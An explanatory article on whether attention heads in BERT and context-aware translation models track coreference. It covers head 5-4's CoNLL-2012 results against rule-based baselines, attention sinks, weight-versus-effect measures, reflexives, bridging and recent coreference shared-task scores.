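# Coreference and anaphora tracking by attention heads in BERT and translation models

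## How attention can link a pronoun to its antecedent

Coreference is the relation between two expressions in a text that stand for the same person or thing. The transformer, the neural network design behind BERT and many translation systems, has no component built to identify coreference, but some of its attention heads link pronouns to the words they stand for. Attention heads are small parallel units that determine how much each word draws on every other word.

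### Mentions, antecedents and the gender of "it"

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, introduce the vocabulary with a news item about an executive, Victoria Chen, who is also called "her", "the 38-year-old" and "she". Each of these phrases is a mention, a word or phrase that refers to a person or thing. "Victoria Chen" and "she" corefer, meaning they refer to the same person. "She" is also an anaphor, because a reader needs an earlier expression to tell whom it refers to. That expression, "Victoria Chen", is its antecedent. Many computational linguists use "anaphor" for any mention that has an antecedent, which would include a second "Victoria Chen" later in the text. In the narrower sense, a repeated name is not an anaphor, though the earlier mention of the same person is still its antecedent.

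English pronouns usually agree with their antecedents in number, person and gender, which helps readers identify the antecedent of "she" much more than that of "it". In the invented example "The bat left the tree. It was hungry.", the form of "it" fits both the bat and the tree, and English doesn't require the writer to specify which one is meant.

To translate "It was hungry" into German, a translator has to know whether "it" refers to the bat or the tree. The German word for "bat", *Fledermaus*, is feminine, and the word for "tree", *Baum*, is masculine, so "it" becomes *sie* if the bat was hungry and *er* if the tree was. A neuter antecedent would call for *es*. The English text doesn't show the gender of the German noun. *Learning Parse and Translation Decisions From Examples With Rich Context* illustrates this with the German words for "spoon", "fork" and "knife", which are masculine,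 feminine and neuter respectively. A system that translates one sentence at a time has only "It was hungry" to work from, so it has to guess. In *A Large-Scale Test Set for the Evaluation of Context-Aware Pronoun Translation*, Müller, Rios and colleagues (2018) counted which German words aligned with "it" in their training data and found *es* in about 33% of cases, *sie* in 8% and *er* in 6%. *Es* is therefore the safest guess, but it is wrong when "it" refers to the bat.

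"It" can be translated into Russian as a masculine, feminine, neuter or plural pronoun. Past-tense verbs and some adjectives have to agree with the pronoun, so one wrong gender can make several words wrong. Voita, Serdyukov and colleagues (2018) argue in *Context-Aware Neural Machine Translation Learns Anaphora Resolution* that this is why ordinary translation training, without coreference labels, rewards a model for finding the antecedent.

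### BERT and the translation model

BERT is a language model from Google that learns by filling in gaps. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes a training procedure that picks 15% of the word pieces in a text at random, replaces 80% of those with a mask token and 10% with random pieces, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. The network then predicts the originals from the words on both sides. In a second task, it judges whether one passage followed another. Neither task marks which pronoun goes with which noun, so any coreference behaviour is a by-product. It presumably arises because a gap such as the one in "The bat left the tree. ___ was hungry" is easier to fill once the network has connected it to the bat.

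BERT's base model has 12 layers with 12 heads each, 144 in all. For every token (a word or piece of a word), each layer takes in a vector, which is a list of numbers, and outputs an updated one. The heads bring in information from other tokens. Attention in BERT runs in both directions, so a pronoun's updated vector can include information from later words as well as earlier ones.

A translation model has two halves. In the design of Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, an encoder reads the source text and a decoder writes the translation one token at a time. If the model is context-aware, meaning that it receives neighbouring sentences too, each of its three kinds of attention offers a route from pronoun to antecedent:

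- Encoder self-attention connects source words with source words, so "it" can draw on "bat".
- Cross-attention connects the decoder with the encoder's output. At the step where the model must produce *sie*, the decoder can draw on "bat" directly, or on "it", whose vector may by then carry information about the bat.
- Decoder self-attention connects the translation with itself. The same step can draw on *Fledermaus*, provided that the German for the previous sentence is part of the input. A mask blocks words that the decoder has yet to write.

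In *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models*, Mąka, Semerci and colleagues (2024) measured all of these routes in models that read the previous sentences and the current one as one text. The route through the decoder looks the most direct for German, since *Fledermaus* is the word whose gender matters. By contrast, Voita and colleagues' model encodes the context sentence separately, and context can reach the source sentence only through one extra attention layer.

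### From scores to a selected word

All three kinds of attention use the same arithmetic. For each token *i* a head multiplies the token's current vector by learned matrices to obtain a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a raw score. A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and the head's output is the weighted sum of the values:

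$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d})} \qquad\qquad o_i = \sum_{j} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here *d* is the number of entries in a query, 64 in BERT-base. Vaswani and colleagues divide by √*d* because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large scores make the softmax's gradients very small, which slows training. The division doesn't change which word gets the most weight. In cross-attention, the queries come from the decoder and the keys and values from the encoder. The model then concatenates the outputs of all the heads in a layer, multiplies them by one more matrix, and adds the result to the token's existing vector.

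Suppose that a head in BERT-base produces the following raw scores from "it" to four words of the bat example (the numbers are invented, and the other words are left out):

| Word | Raw score | Divided by √64 = 8 | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bat | 24 | 3.0 | 20.09 | 0.63 |
| left | 4 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.05 |
| tree | 16 | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.23 |
| hungry | 8 | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.09 |

The exponentials add up to 31.84, and each word's weight is its exponential divided by that total. A word that scores one point higher than another in the third column gets about 2.7 times the weight, so a modest lead for "bat" over "tree" produces very unequal weights.

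"Bat" has the largest weight, so the head "selects" it. The word is shorthand for a convention in *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019), which treats each head as a classifier that needs no training and whose output for a given word is the other word that receives the most weight. Scoring a head then requires only a text in which people have marked the coreference links. Antecedent selection accuracy is the percentage of mentions for which the selected word is the head word of a correct antecedent. (A head word is the main word of a phrase, such as "bat" in "the hungry bat", and is unrelated to attention heads.) The best of the 144 heads, head 4 in layer 5 ("head 5-4"), reaches 65%.

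This simple convention ignores the margin between attention weights, so a split of 0.63 to 0.23 counts the same as one of 0.26 to 0.25. It also assigns an antecedent to every word, including words that have none, and the test does not penalise this because it includes only mentions known to have an antecedent.

BERT's vocabulary holds only about 30,000 word pieces, so rarer words are split into several pieces. Clark and colleagues found that this happened to about 8% of the words in their data. They sum the attention weights to a split word's pieces and average the weights from them. For example, if "pipistrelle" is split in two and the weights from "it" to the pieces are 0.30 and 0.25, the weight from "it" to the whole word is 0.55. If the weights from the two pieces to "bat" are 0.6 and 0.2, the weight from "pipistrelle" to "bat" is 0.4. This method keeps each word's outgoing weights adding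 up to 1, whereas summing in both directions would give "pipistrelle" a total of 2. Mąka and colleagues instead take the largest weight when a phrase covers several tokens, so average weights from the two papers are not quite on the same scale.

### Attention to separator tokens

BERT's input contains some tokens that are not words. A classification token opens the text, and a separator token follows each passage. Clark and colleagues used 128-token inputs with two separators, which would together get about 1/64 of the attention if heads spread it evenly. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to them.

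They suggest that a head puts its weight on separators when its function does not apply. Head 8-10, for example, links direct objects to their verbs, and for words that are not nouns it mostly points at a separator. Softmax lends this explanation some support, because the weights must add up to 1 and a head cannot put weight on nothing. In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) proved a version of this idea for an artificial task, in which a model must output an average of earlier tokens at one marked position and zero everywhere else. A single softmax layer can get the error close to zero only by putting nearly all its weight on a fixed opening token at every unmarked position. A variant of attention whose weights need not add up to 1 solves the task with no weight on that token. The theorem covers simplified models that read from left to right,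 so it shows how softmax can force weight onto one token but leaves open what BERT does with its separators.

In *Quantizable Transformers*, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) found that one head of BERT-base put nearly all its attention weight on separators, full stops and commas, whose value vectors were small. Even with large weights, these vectors add little to a word's representation, so the head leaves it almost unchanged.

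Alternatively, the separator may gather information about the whole passage and distribute it to every word. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found both behaviours in the same image-processing transformers and showed that attention weights alone are not enough to distinguish them. Clark and colleagues had earlier doubted that BERT's separators gather information in this way, for two reasons. The separators put more than 90% of their attention on themselves and each other, so they take in little from the rest of the passage. And from layer 5 onwards, small changes in the attention to separators would hardly alter BERT's predictions.

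Analysts therefore leave these tokens out. Clark and colleagues ignore the separator and classification tokens when picking the most-attended word, and report that this makes little difference to accuracy for most heads. Voita and colleagues found that their translation model put most of its context attention on the tokens marking the start and end of the context sentence, and they count only attention to actual words, excluding punctuation, as useful.

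Excluding the separator is reasonable, but it can make a head seem to rely on the antecedent more than it does. If a separator with a scaled score of 6 is added to the bat example, it takes 93% of the weight, and the weight on "bat" drops from 0.63 to 0.05. The order of the four words stays the same, so the head still selects "bat" when the separator is left out, even though it now hardly uses that word.

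### Matching, affecting and being needed

The trouble with separators is one case of a general gap between weight and effect. The output formula multiplies each weight by a value vector, and those vectors differ in length. In the arithmetic of *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021), a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes twice as much as the maximum weight of 1 on a vector of length 1. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of the whole product instead:

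$$\lVert \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j) \rVert, \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

where $f(x_j)$ is token *j*'s vector after the value matrix and the output matrix have transformed it. In BERT-base the weights on separators and the lengths of their transformed vectors ran in opposite directions, with a rank correlation of −0.69, and the large weights largely cancelled out. For ordinary words Kobayashi and colleagues found almost no such relation (−0.06). Over all tokens, the typical length lay between 0.78 and 1.22 times the average for the head. A lead like that of "bat" over "tree" would normally survive a correction of that size, so weights are a much better guide between two nouns than between a noun and a separator.

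Even the corrected figure measures only what one head adds to one vector. Eleven other heads add to the same vector, and later layers may or may not use what this head added. So saying that a head "resolves pronouns" can mean several things, and each needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim about an attention head that seems to link pronouns to antecedents is that its weights match the antecedents. Comparing the weights with human annotation can establish this without changing the model. A stronger claim is that the head affects the output, which can be tested with an intervention that changes only that head and checks whether the predicted word or translated pronoun changes. The strongest claim is that the model needs the head, so that it gets pronouns wrong when the head is removed. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) makes a related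 distinction between plausible explanations, which fit human intuition, and faithful ones, which correctly predict what an intervention will do.

These claims are not interchangeable. Mąka and colleagues altered heads in translation models and found that changing some heads that had put a lot of weight on the antecedent made no difference to pronoun accuracy. Some heads that had put little weight there improved accuracy when their weight was forced onto the antecedent. A head can also affect the output without being needed, because other heads may carry the same information or, as Kadem and Zheng point out, compensate only when it is removed. A loss of accuracy after removing a head is not conclusive evidence that the head tracks coreference, since the removal can push later layers into states that never arise in normal use, and the head may have served other functions.

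## BERT's coreference head compared with rule-based systems

Clark and colleagues reported that head 5-4 in BERT-base matches mentions to their antecedents with 65% accuracy, which is the best-known evidence that an attention head's weights can do this. For comparison, they also ran simple hand-written rules on the same task, and the rules did slightly better.

### The CoNLL-2012 test

The test uses CoNLL-2012, a standard collection of English texts, from newswire to telephone conversations, in which annotators marked the mentions and grouped those that corefer. *Learning Anaphoricity and Antecedent Ranking Features for Coreference Resolution* (Wiseman, Rush and colleagues, 2015) reports that it contains 3,493 documents and 1.6 million words, with about 195,000 annotated mentions. The annotators did not mark people or things that a text mentions only once.

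Clark and colleagues cut each document to 128 tokens to save memory and ran BERT-base on it without further training. They computed the antecedent selection accuracy of each of the 144 attention heads, counting a choice as correct if it was the head word of any of the mention's antecedents.

Under this definition, an attention head gets no credit for selecting "Elena" if the antecedent is "Elena Ruiz", because the head word is "Ruiz". Read literally, the definition also gives no credit for selecting a later mention of the same person, although BERT can attend to later words as well as earlier ones. But if a text has already mentioned Ruiz four times, selecting the head word of any of those mentions counts as correct.

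The experimenters supply the mentions, so neither the rules nor the heads have to find them. This helps the rules more, because a rule picks only from the mentions, while an attention head picks from all the words. CoNLL-2012 has about one annotated mention for every eight words, so a rule has at most 15 or so candidates in a 128-token text.

### Four rules on a short passage

Two of the baselines are very simple: one picks the nearest other mention, and the other picks the nearest mention with the same head word. The rule-based system tries four rules in order and returns the nearest mention that satisfies the earliest rule possible:

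1. The whole phrase is the same.
2. The head word is the same.
3. Number, gender and person agree.
4. Any other mention will do.

Take this invented passage: "Elena Ruiz sold an old plane to the museum. The museum thanked Ruiz. She had flown the aircraft for years. They now display it." Six of its mentions have an antecedent. Assuming that the system knows Ruiz to be a woman, the baselines choose as follows:

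| Mention | Stands for | Nearest mention | Same head word | Four rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The museum | the museum | the museum (right) | the museum (right) | the museum (right, rule 1) |
| Ruiz | Elena Ruiz | The museum (wrong) | Elena Ruiz (right) | Elena Ruiz (right, rule 2) |
| She | Elena Ruiz | Ruiz (right) | none | Ruiz (right, rule 3) |
| the aircraft | the plane | She (wrong) | none | The museum (wrong, rule 3) |
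| They | the museum | the aircraft (wrong) | none | the aircraft (wrong, rule 4) |
| it | the plane | They (wrong) | none | the aircraft (right, rule 3) |

The rules resolve four of the six cases correctly. They fail on "the aircraft" because "museum" is also singular and neuter, and is nearer than "plane". An attention head that responds to similar meanings could select "plane" here. It might also connect "They" with "museum", since museums display things. But a head can make mistakes that the rules avoid. For "She", it might put its largest weight on "thanked", which isn't part of any mention.

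Clark and colleagues took the idea of ordered rules from a much larger system. *Stanford's Multi-Pass Sieve Coreference Resolution System at the CoNLL-2011 Shared Task* (Lee, Peirsman and colleagues, 2011) describes 13 steps, or "sieves". The first finds the mentions, and the second links speakers to words such as "I" and "you". Several kinds of string matching follow. Pronouns come last, because pronoun rules make the most mistakes and benefit from the links already in place. Linked mentions share their attributes. For example, once the system has linked "a group of students" to "five students", the pair counts as both singular and plural, so the system can later link it to a singular or a plural mention.

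One of the 13 sieves would solve the aircraft problem. It looks for chains of related meanings in WordNet, a database of English word senses, and Lee and colleagues give "plane" and "aircraft" as a pair that it links correctly. But when the system had to find the mentions itself, this sieve and another that matches aliases lowered the CoNLL F1 score on development data from 59.1 to 58.8. This score runs from 0 to 100 and covers the complete task, including finding the mentions. Lee and colleagues therefore left both sieves out of their competition entry, which came first in both tracks with scores of 57.8 and 58.3. Stanford's CoreNLP toolkit, which Voita and colleagues used to evaluate translation attention, includes a version of the sieve system. Head 5-4 has been compared only with the simpler four-rule system.

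### The results

Clark and colleagues report these accuracies, in per cent:

| System | All | Pronouns | Proper names | Nominal mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest mention | 27 | 29 | 29 | 19 |
| Same head word | 52 | 47 | 67 | 40 |
| Four rules | 69 | 70 | 77 | 60 |
| Neural system | 83 | – | – | – |
| Head 5-4 | 65 | 64 | 73 | 58 |

Nominal mentions are descriptive phrases such as "the aircraft". The neural system is Wiseman and colleagues' model, which, unlike BERT, was trained on text annotated for coreference. Its 83% is only roughly comparable because it was measured on whole documents, with a different way of finding mentions.

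Head 5-4 scores 13 points higher than head-word matching and 4 points lower than the rule-based system. The survey *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) describes the head more favorably, as performing "on par with a rule-based system".

The head comes closest to the rules on nominal mentions, where it trails by 2 points, compared with 4 on names and 6 on pronouns. Clark and colleagues suggest that this may be because it can match synonyms loosely, and they point to an example in one of their attention maps. The scores are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it. The head gets 58% of nominal mentions right and head-word matching gets 40%, so the head succeeds where head-word matching fails on at least 18% of them. But the four rules reach 60% without any knowledge of synonyms, because agreement and nearness add 20 points to head-word matching. A direct test would score only the nominal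 mentions whose head words differ from those of all their antecedents, and the published breakdown by mention type doesn't separate these out.

### Repeated words

Much of the attention head's score could come from repeated words. Head-word matching alone gets 52% of all mentions right and 67% of names, only 6 points below the attention head's score for names. In the CoNLL-2012 development data, Wiseman and colleagues counted about 5,700 non-pronoun mentions that have an antecedent. About 4,700 of them share their head word with an earlier mention, though not always a coreferent one.

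Repetition matters for pronouns too. Head-word matching doesn't use gender or grammar, yet it gets 47% of pronouns right, because texts often use the same pronoun for the same person several times in a row. A head that links each "she" to the previous "she" is scored as correct even if it never links any of them to a name. Wiseman and colleagues found that almost 30% of the pronouns with an antecedent belong to groups that contain only pronouns, mainly in broadcast and telephone conversations. The 64% for pronouns therefore doesn't measure how often head 5-4 identifies who "she" is, which is the kind of identification a translation model would need for the "it" in the bat example.

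Deshpande and Narasimhan (2020), in *Guiding Attention for Self-Supervised Learning with Transformers*, repeated the test on CoNLL-2012 and added a useful control, a network with random weights that had never seen any text. They also tested RoBERTa, a model with BERT's architecture and a longer training on more data. In each case they report the model's best head:

| Model | All | Pronouns | Proper names | Nominal mentions |
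|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 66 | 72 | 73 | 48 |
| Untrained RoBERTa | 50 | 47 | 60 | 41 |
| BERT-base | 70 | 68 | 76 | 64 |
| RoBERTa-base | 74 | 74 | 76 | 71 |

The untrained network scores 50%, so training accounts for about 20 of BERT's 70 points. The gain is largest for nominal mentions and pronouns. Deshpande and Narasimhan don't explain how the untrained network does this well. Repeated words are the most obvious explanation, because its scores are close to those of head-word matching in the first experiment (47% on pronouns for both, 41% and 40% on nominal mentions), but similar averages don't prove that the two get the same mentions right.

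In the replication, BERT's best head is also 4 points ahead of the rules instead of 4 behind. One likely reason is that Deshpande and Narasimhan describe a looser criterion, which accepts any token of the antecedent, so "Elena" would count. Their rules also do much worse on nominal mentions, with 48% instead of 60%. A 4-point gap in either direction seems to depend on such details, so neither experiment is good evidence that the head beats the rules or loses to them. In both experiments, some trained head does clearly better than word matching.

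A second test by Deshpande and Narasimhan removes repeated words as a cue. They used 10,000 artificial examples such as "The CEO led her company to success", each with a distracting sentence like "The people were happy" added. A head cannot link "her" to "CEO" by matching identical words. BERT's best head found the antecedent in 97% of cases and RoBERTa's in 99%, compared with about 27% for the untrained network. This is good evidence that training produces heads that do more than match words, although the sentences are short and very regular, and the best head here may not be the best on CoNLL-2012. Winograd sentences, in which agreement and word order don't reveal the antecedent, are a much harder test of the same ability.

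### Choosing the best of 144 heads

Reporting the highest of 144 scores can overstate how good that head is, because luck partly determines which head scores highest. The usual remedy is to choose the head on one set of documents and score it on another. Clark and colleagues don't mention such a split. Their repository, *attention analysis*, doesn't settle the matter, because it covers the syntax experiments but not the coreference ones, whose code is to be added "soon".

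Picking the best of 144 heads probably inflates its score only slightly. If the test included 3,000 mentions, chance variation in a score of 65% would have a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. Even if all 144 heads were equally good, the top-scoring head would be expected to score only 2 or 3 points above its true accuracy. If one head is really better than the rest, the inflation is smaller. This cannot explain a 13-point lead over head-word matching, but it could matter for the 4-point gap between the head and the rule-based system.

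*BERT for Coreference Resolution* (Suresh, 2019), a Stanford student project, used separate data to choose a head and to test it. Suresh scored all 144 heads on the validation part of GAP, a set of Wikipedia passages with ambiguous pronouns. The chosen head, the 11th in layer 9, reached an F1 of 68.6 on the test part, compared with 66.9 for a rule based on parallel sentence structure. This is a different head from 5-4, so the best head seems to depend on the text and the kind of mention.

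Researchers have also looked for such heads in other models. *Coreference-Aware Dialogue Summarization* (2021) ranks the heads of BART, a model that reads a text and writes a new one, by the cosine similarity between each head's attention matrix and an ideal matrix built from coreference links. This measure uses all the attention weights instead of just the largest. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) identifies two "Pronoun Selection" heads in a later language model.

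These experiments use English text from CoNLL-2012 and GAP, and the method would need changes for some other languages. Spanish speakers usually leave out a subject pronoun when the verb makes the subject clear. In *intentó frenar* ("he tried to brake"), there is no pronoun whose attention a researcher could read. They might use the verb's attention instead, but the same weights would also have to represent the verb's other relations.

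### Good language models without a coreference head

Deshpande and Narasimhan mainly wanted to speed up training. They added a penalty that pushes heads towards fixed patterns, such as attending to the next token, the previous one or the first one in the text. The penalty fades out during training. They guided half of the heads in one model and all of them in another, and compared both with a RoBERTa model they trained for equally long without the penalty.

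The guided models were better at filling gaps, with validation losses of 2.29 and 2.31 against 2.47 (lower is better). But their best heads selected a correct antecedent only 28% and 21% of the time, compared with 68% for the ordinary model and 50% for the untrained one. According to Deshpande and Narasimhan, the guided heads cannot attend to the antecedent because they put most of their attention on the prescribed pattern.

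This result weakens the idea that a network learns coreference by developing a dedicated head. A model can evidently predict missing words well without any single head whose largest attention weight falls on the antecedent. It may still use the antecedent through smaller weights, or through several heads and layers together, which checking only the most-attended word would miss. The result also doesn't show whether BERT, which does have such a head, relies on it. Testing that requires altering BERT's own attention.

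### Mentions without an antecedent

The test includes only mentions that have an antecedent, but most candidate mentions in real text have none. Wiseman and colleagues extracted nearly every noun phrase and pronoun from the development documents. About 13,000 of these had an antecedent and about 34,000 did not, either because they were the first mention of something or because nothing else in the text referred to the same thing.

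If head 5-4 linked all 47,000 to an antecedent and kept its 65% accuracy on those that have one, it would produce about 8,500 correct links and 38,500 wrong ones. Only 18% of its links would be correct. The four rules would do about as badly, since rule 4 accepts anything.

A usable coreference system needs a way to indicate that a mention has no antecedent. Wiseman and colleagues' model scores "no antecedent" as an option alongside the candidates. An attention head might do something similar by putting its weight on a separator token, as head 8-10 does for words that aren't nouns. But Clark and colleagues ignore separators when they pick the word that receives the most attention, and they don't report what head 5-4 does with first mentions. Comparing head 5-4's weight on separators for mentions with and without an antecedent would be an easy way to test this.

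Trained systems also make most of their mistakes in deciding whether a mention has an antecedent. Wiseman and colleagues' best model made about 5,400 errors on the development data. In about 2,300 of these, it gave an antecedent to a mention that had none, and in about 1,800 it failed to give one to a mention that did. In only about 1,250 did the mention have an antecedent and the model pick the wrong one. Antecedent selection accuracy measures just this last kind of error, which is less than a quarter of the total.

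The 128-token limit also makes the task easier. An average CoNLL-2012 document has about 460 words, so the limit removes more than two thirds of it. In the remaining text, no antecedent is more than 127 tokens away, and there are relatively few wrong candidates. This helps the rules as much as the head, so the comparison between them is fair, but neither score applies to whole documents. Distances can be much greater in longer texts. In *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution*, Novák, Konopík and colleagues (2026) measured the distance between the first and last mentions of the same person or thing. In one collection of French novels, this distance is over 11,000 words for 5% of the people and things mentioned more than once.

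### Dedicated systems in 2025 and 2026

The competition that Novák and colleagues describe is a good guide to how well purpose-built systems now perform. The 2026 edition covered 27 datasets in 19 languages. The winner, CorPipeEnsemble, scored 77.11 on average and combines seven copies of a large multilingual text model trained for coreference. The best entry based on a generative language model, LLM-LatticeNLP, scored 74.32. It is a version of Google's Gemma 3 that its developer trained to write coreference labels into the text. A year earlier, generative models were 13 points behind the best system, which scored 75.84 on a somewhat different set of texts.

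On the three English datasets, CorPipeEnsemble scored between 77.4 and 85.3, and LLM-LatticeNLP scored marginally higher on one of them, a collection of literary texts. CoNLL-2012 was not among the datasets. An entry without a neural network, which relies on statistical mention detection and hand-designed cues such as word similarity and agreement, scored only 35.24. An entry that gave Claude Haiku 4.5 instructions and a few examples, with no training, scored 46.19, below the 54.54 of the organisers' baseline, a 2021 design built on a multilingual BERT. Nobody entered the strongest language models of 2026, so the competition doesn't show how well they would do.

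The winner's 77 and head 5-4's 65 measure different things, so they don't show that a single head performs nearly as well as the winner. The 77 is a CoNLL F1 score, the average of three scores that each combine precision (how much of the system's output is right) with recall (how much of the right answer it finds). Of the three, MUC is based on links, B³ on mentions and CEAF-e on whole entities. A system has to find the mentions itself and sort them into groups, one for each person or thing.

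An invented example shows how much the measures can differ. A story mentions Ann four times and then Beth four times. Six of the eight mentions have an antecedent. A system links five of them correctly but links the third mention of Beth to Ann, so its antecedent selection accuracy is 83%. Because the fourth mention of Beth is correctly linked to the third, it also ends up in Ann's group. MUC is 83, B³ is 71 and CEAF-e is 73, which average to a CoNLL F1 of 76, even though the system found every mention.

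If the system must also choose an antecedent for the first mention of Beth, it can only choose Ann, so all eight mentions end up in one group. CoNLL F1 drops to 68, but antecedent selection accuracy is still 83% because it excludes Beth's first mention, which has no correct antecedent.

Wiseman and colleagues report both measures on the same development documents. When their network only had to choose an antecedent for mentions known to have one, it was right 82.86% of the time, which is evidently the source of the 83% in the comparison with head 5-4. The full model, which also had to decide which mentions have an antecedent, got a CoNLL F1 of 64.38. This happens to be close to head 5-4's accuracy, but the head has never been tested on the full task.

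## Reflexives, bridging and Winograd sentences

On CoNLL-2012, an attention head can score well by linking repeated words or picking a nearby mention. Those cues are much less useful on some other tests. A reflexive such as "himself" shares no word with its antecedent, and an experimenter can put a wrong noun closer to it than the right one. In bridging, the anaphor and its antecedent refer to different things. In Winograd sentences, changing one word changes the antecedent, so always choosing the nearer noun is right exactly half the time.

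### Reflexives with distractor nouns

In "the lord that can hurt the prince could comfort himself", "himself" can only refer to the lord. A reflexive object refers to the subject of its own verb, and "the prince" is the object of a different verb, "hurt". But "the prince" is also masculine and is closer to "himself", so a rule that picks the nearest noun with the right number and gender would wrongly choose it.

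Lin, Tan and Frank (2019), in *Open Sesame*, generated 10,000 sentences for each of eight patterns like this one. They ran them through the uncased version of BERT-base, which ignores capital letters, and measured how the reflexive's attention was divided between the antecedent and the other nouns, the distractors. For each layer *l*, they add up the weights from the reflexive *Y* to the words of a noun phrase *x* and average the result over the layer's 12 heads. The confusion score is the negative logarithm of the antecedent's share:

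$$\mathrm{attn}_l(x, Y) = \frac{1}{12}\sum_{h=1}^{12}\sum_{j \in x}\alpha^{(l,h)}_{Yj} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{conf}_l = -\log_2 \frac{\mathrm{attn}_l(x_1, Y)}{\sum_i \mathrm{attn}_l(x_i, Y)}$$

Here $x_1$ is the antecedent and the other $x_i$ are the distractors. If "himself" gives an average weight of 0.06 to "the lord" and 0.02 to "the prince", the lord's share is 75% and the score is 0.42. The score is 0 if the distractors get nothing. An even split gives 1 with one distractor and about 1.58 with two. These are the averages over all 12 layers:

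| Sentence | Even split | Mean confusion |
|---|---|---|
| the lord could comfort the wizard by himself | 1 | 1.01 |
| the lord could comfort the witch by himself | 1 | 0.92 |
| the lord that can hurt the prince could comfort himself | 1 | 0.99 |
| the lord that can hurt the princess could comfort himself | 1 | 0.89 |
| the lord that can hurt the prince could comfort the wizard by himself | 1.58 | 1.57 |
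| the lord that can hurt the princess could comfort the wizard by himself | 1.58 | 1.52 |
| the lord that can hurt the prince could comfort the witch by himself | 1.58 | 1.49 |
| the lord that can hurt the princess could comfort the witch by himself | 1.58 | 1.39 |

In the three sentences with a wizard, "by himself" could also describe the wizard. Lin and colleagues count only the lord as the antecedent, so high confusion there is not necessarily a mistake. The other five sentences have one possible antecedent, so their scores would ideally be 0, but all five are close to what an even split of attention would give. The lowest one-distractor score, 0.89, means the lord gets about 54% of the two nouns' combined attention.

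Gender has a small but consistent effect. Changing a distractor from male to female lowers the confusion score in every case, by 0.05 to 0.13. Whether grammar allows the distractor as an antecedent matters even less. In a regression over all the sentences, a male distractor inside the relative clause, which grammar rules out, adds 0.57 to the score, while a male object, which grammar allows, adds 0.60. People seem to handle this better. Lin and colleagues cite a 2013 reading experiment in which readers were disturbed by intruding nouns when matching verbs to subjects, but not when interpreting reflexives.

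In the regression, confusion falls by about 0.03 with each higher layer. For the sentence with the prince in the relative clause, the fitted score falls from 1.20 in layer 1 to 0.87 in layer 12, so the lord's share rises from about 44% to 55%. The lord's low share in layer 1 would make sense if early layers favour nearby words. In a separate experiment, Lin and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read a word's position from its vector. The classifiers were almost perfect in layers 1 to 3 and much worse from layer 4 onwards. Confusion also rises briefly at layer 4, but Lin and colleagues don't explain the connection.

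These results don't rule out a specialised head, because the score averages over all heads. Suppose one head in a layer puts 0.60 on the lord and 0.05 on the prince, and the other 11 put 0.05 on each. The layer's confusion is then 0.61. If the other 11 layers each score 1, the mean is 0.97, which is hard to distinguish from an even split. Scoring BERT-base's 144 heads one at a time on the same sentences would show whether such a head exists. How accurately BERT handles reflexives is a separate question, which experimenters can investigate by flattening its attention and checking what it then predicts.

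### Bridging from "the economy" to Poland

When a news report about Poland mentions "the economy", readers take this to be Poland's economy. The phrase is an anaphor because its interpretation depends on "Poland", but the two don't corefer, since an economy is not a country. Linguists call this relation bridging. An attention head cannot find the antecedent by matching words or checking gender and number, but it can still use related meanings and nearness.

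Pandit and Hou (2021), in *Probing for Bridging Inference in Transformer Language Models*, looked for bridging in the attention of BERT-base-cased. They used ISNotes, a collection of news texts with 663 annotated bridging anaphors, and kept the 622 whose antecedent is a noun phrase. For each head, they divided the attention weight from the anaphor's main word to the antecedent's main word by the anaphor's total attention to all tokens except separators and other special tokens. They also measured this share from the antecedent to the anaphor.

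They first gave BERT only the sentences containing the anaphor and the antecedent. The signal was strongest in the highest layers, followed by the lowest, and weak in the middle layers except for the first head in layer 5. They then restored all the sentences in between and grouped the anaphors by distance. The signal in the low layers faded as the distance grew, but a few heads remained fairly consistent: 5:1, 9:12, 11:3 and 12:2 to 12:4 (layer:head).

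Even so, the overall signal fell with distance. This could be partly because attention is divided among more words, which shrinks the antecedent's share even if its weight relative to other words stays the same. Pandit and Hou mention a correction for sentence length but don't give its formula, so it is hard to judge how much of the decline it removes. Comparing the antecedent's weight with that of other nouns in the same text would avoid the problem. Distance matters less in practice because 77% of the anaphors have their antecedent in the same sentence or one of the two before it.

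Head 5-4, the best coreference head on CoNLL-2012, is not on the list of bridging heads. This would be informative only if both experiments used the same network. The cased and uncased versions of BERT-base were trained separately, so head 4 in layer 5 of one has no particular connection with head 4 in layer 5 of the other. The numbering is less of a problem because neither possible label is on the list. Pandit and Hou count from 1, so head 5-4 would be 5:4 in their system, or 6:5 if its original label counted from 0. Even if the network is the same, the absence is not surprising, because there is no obvious reason to expect a head that links mentions of the same thing to link an economy to a country.

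It is also unclear whether the listed heads respond to bridging or to related words in general. In individual examples, Pandit and Hou found that the heads gave the antecedent more than 70% of the attention when the pair had close meanings, such as "basement" and "house" or "infection" and "disease", but less than 10% when the pair depended on context, such as "pool" and "OPEC". A head that links related words would produce the same pattern. Pandit and Hou present the signals as heat maps and don't report how often each head would select the antecedent over the other nouns, so the heads' accuracy cannot be compared with head 5-4's.

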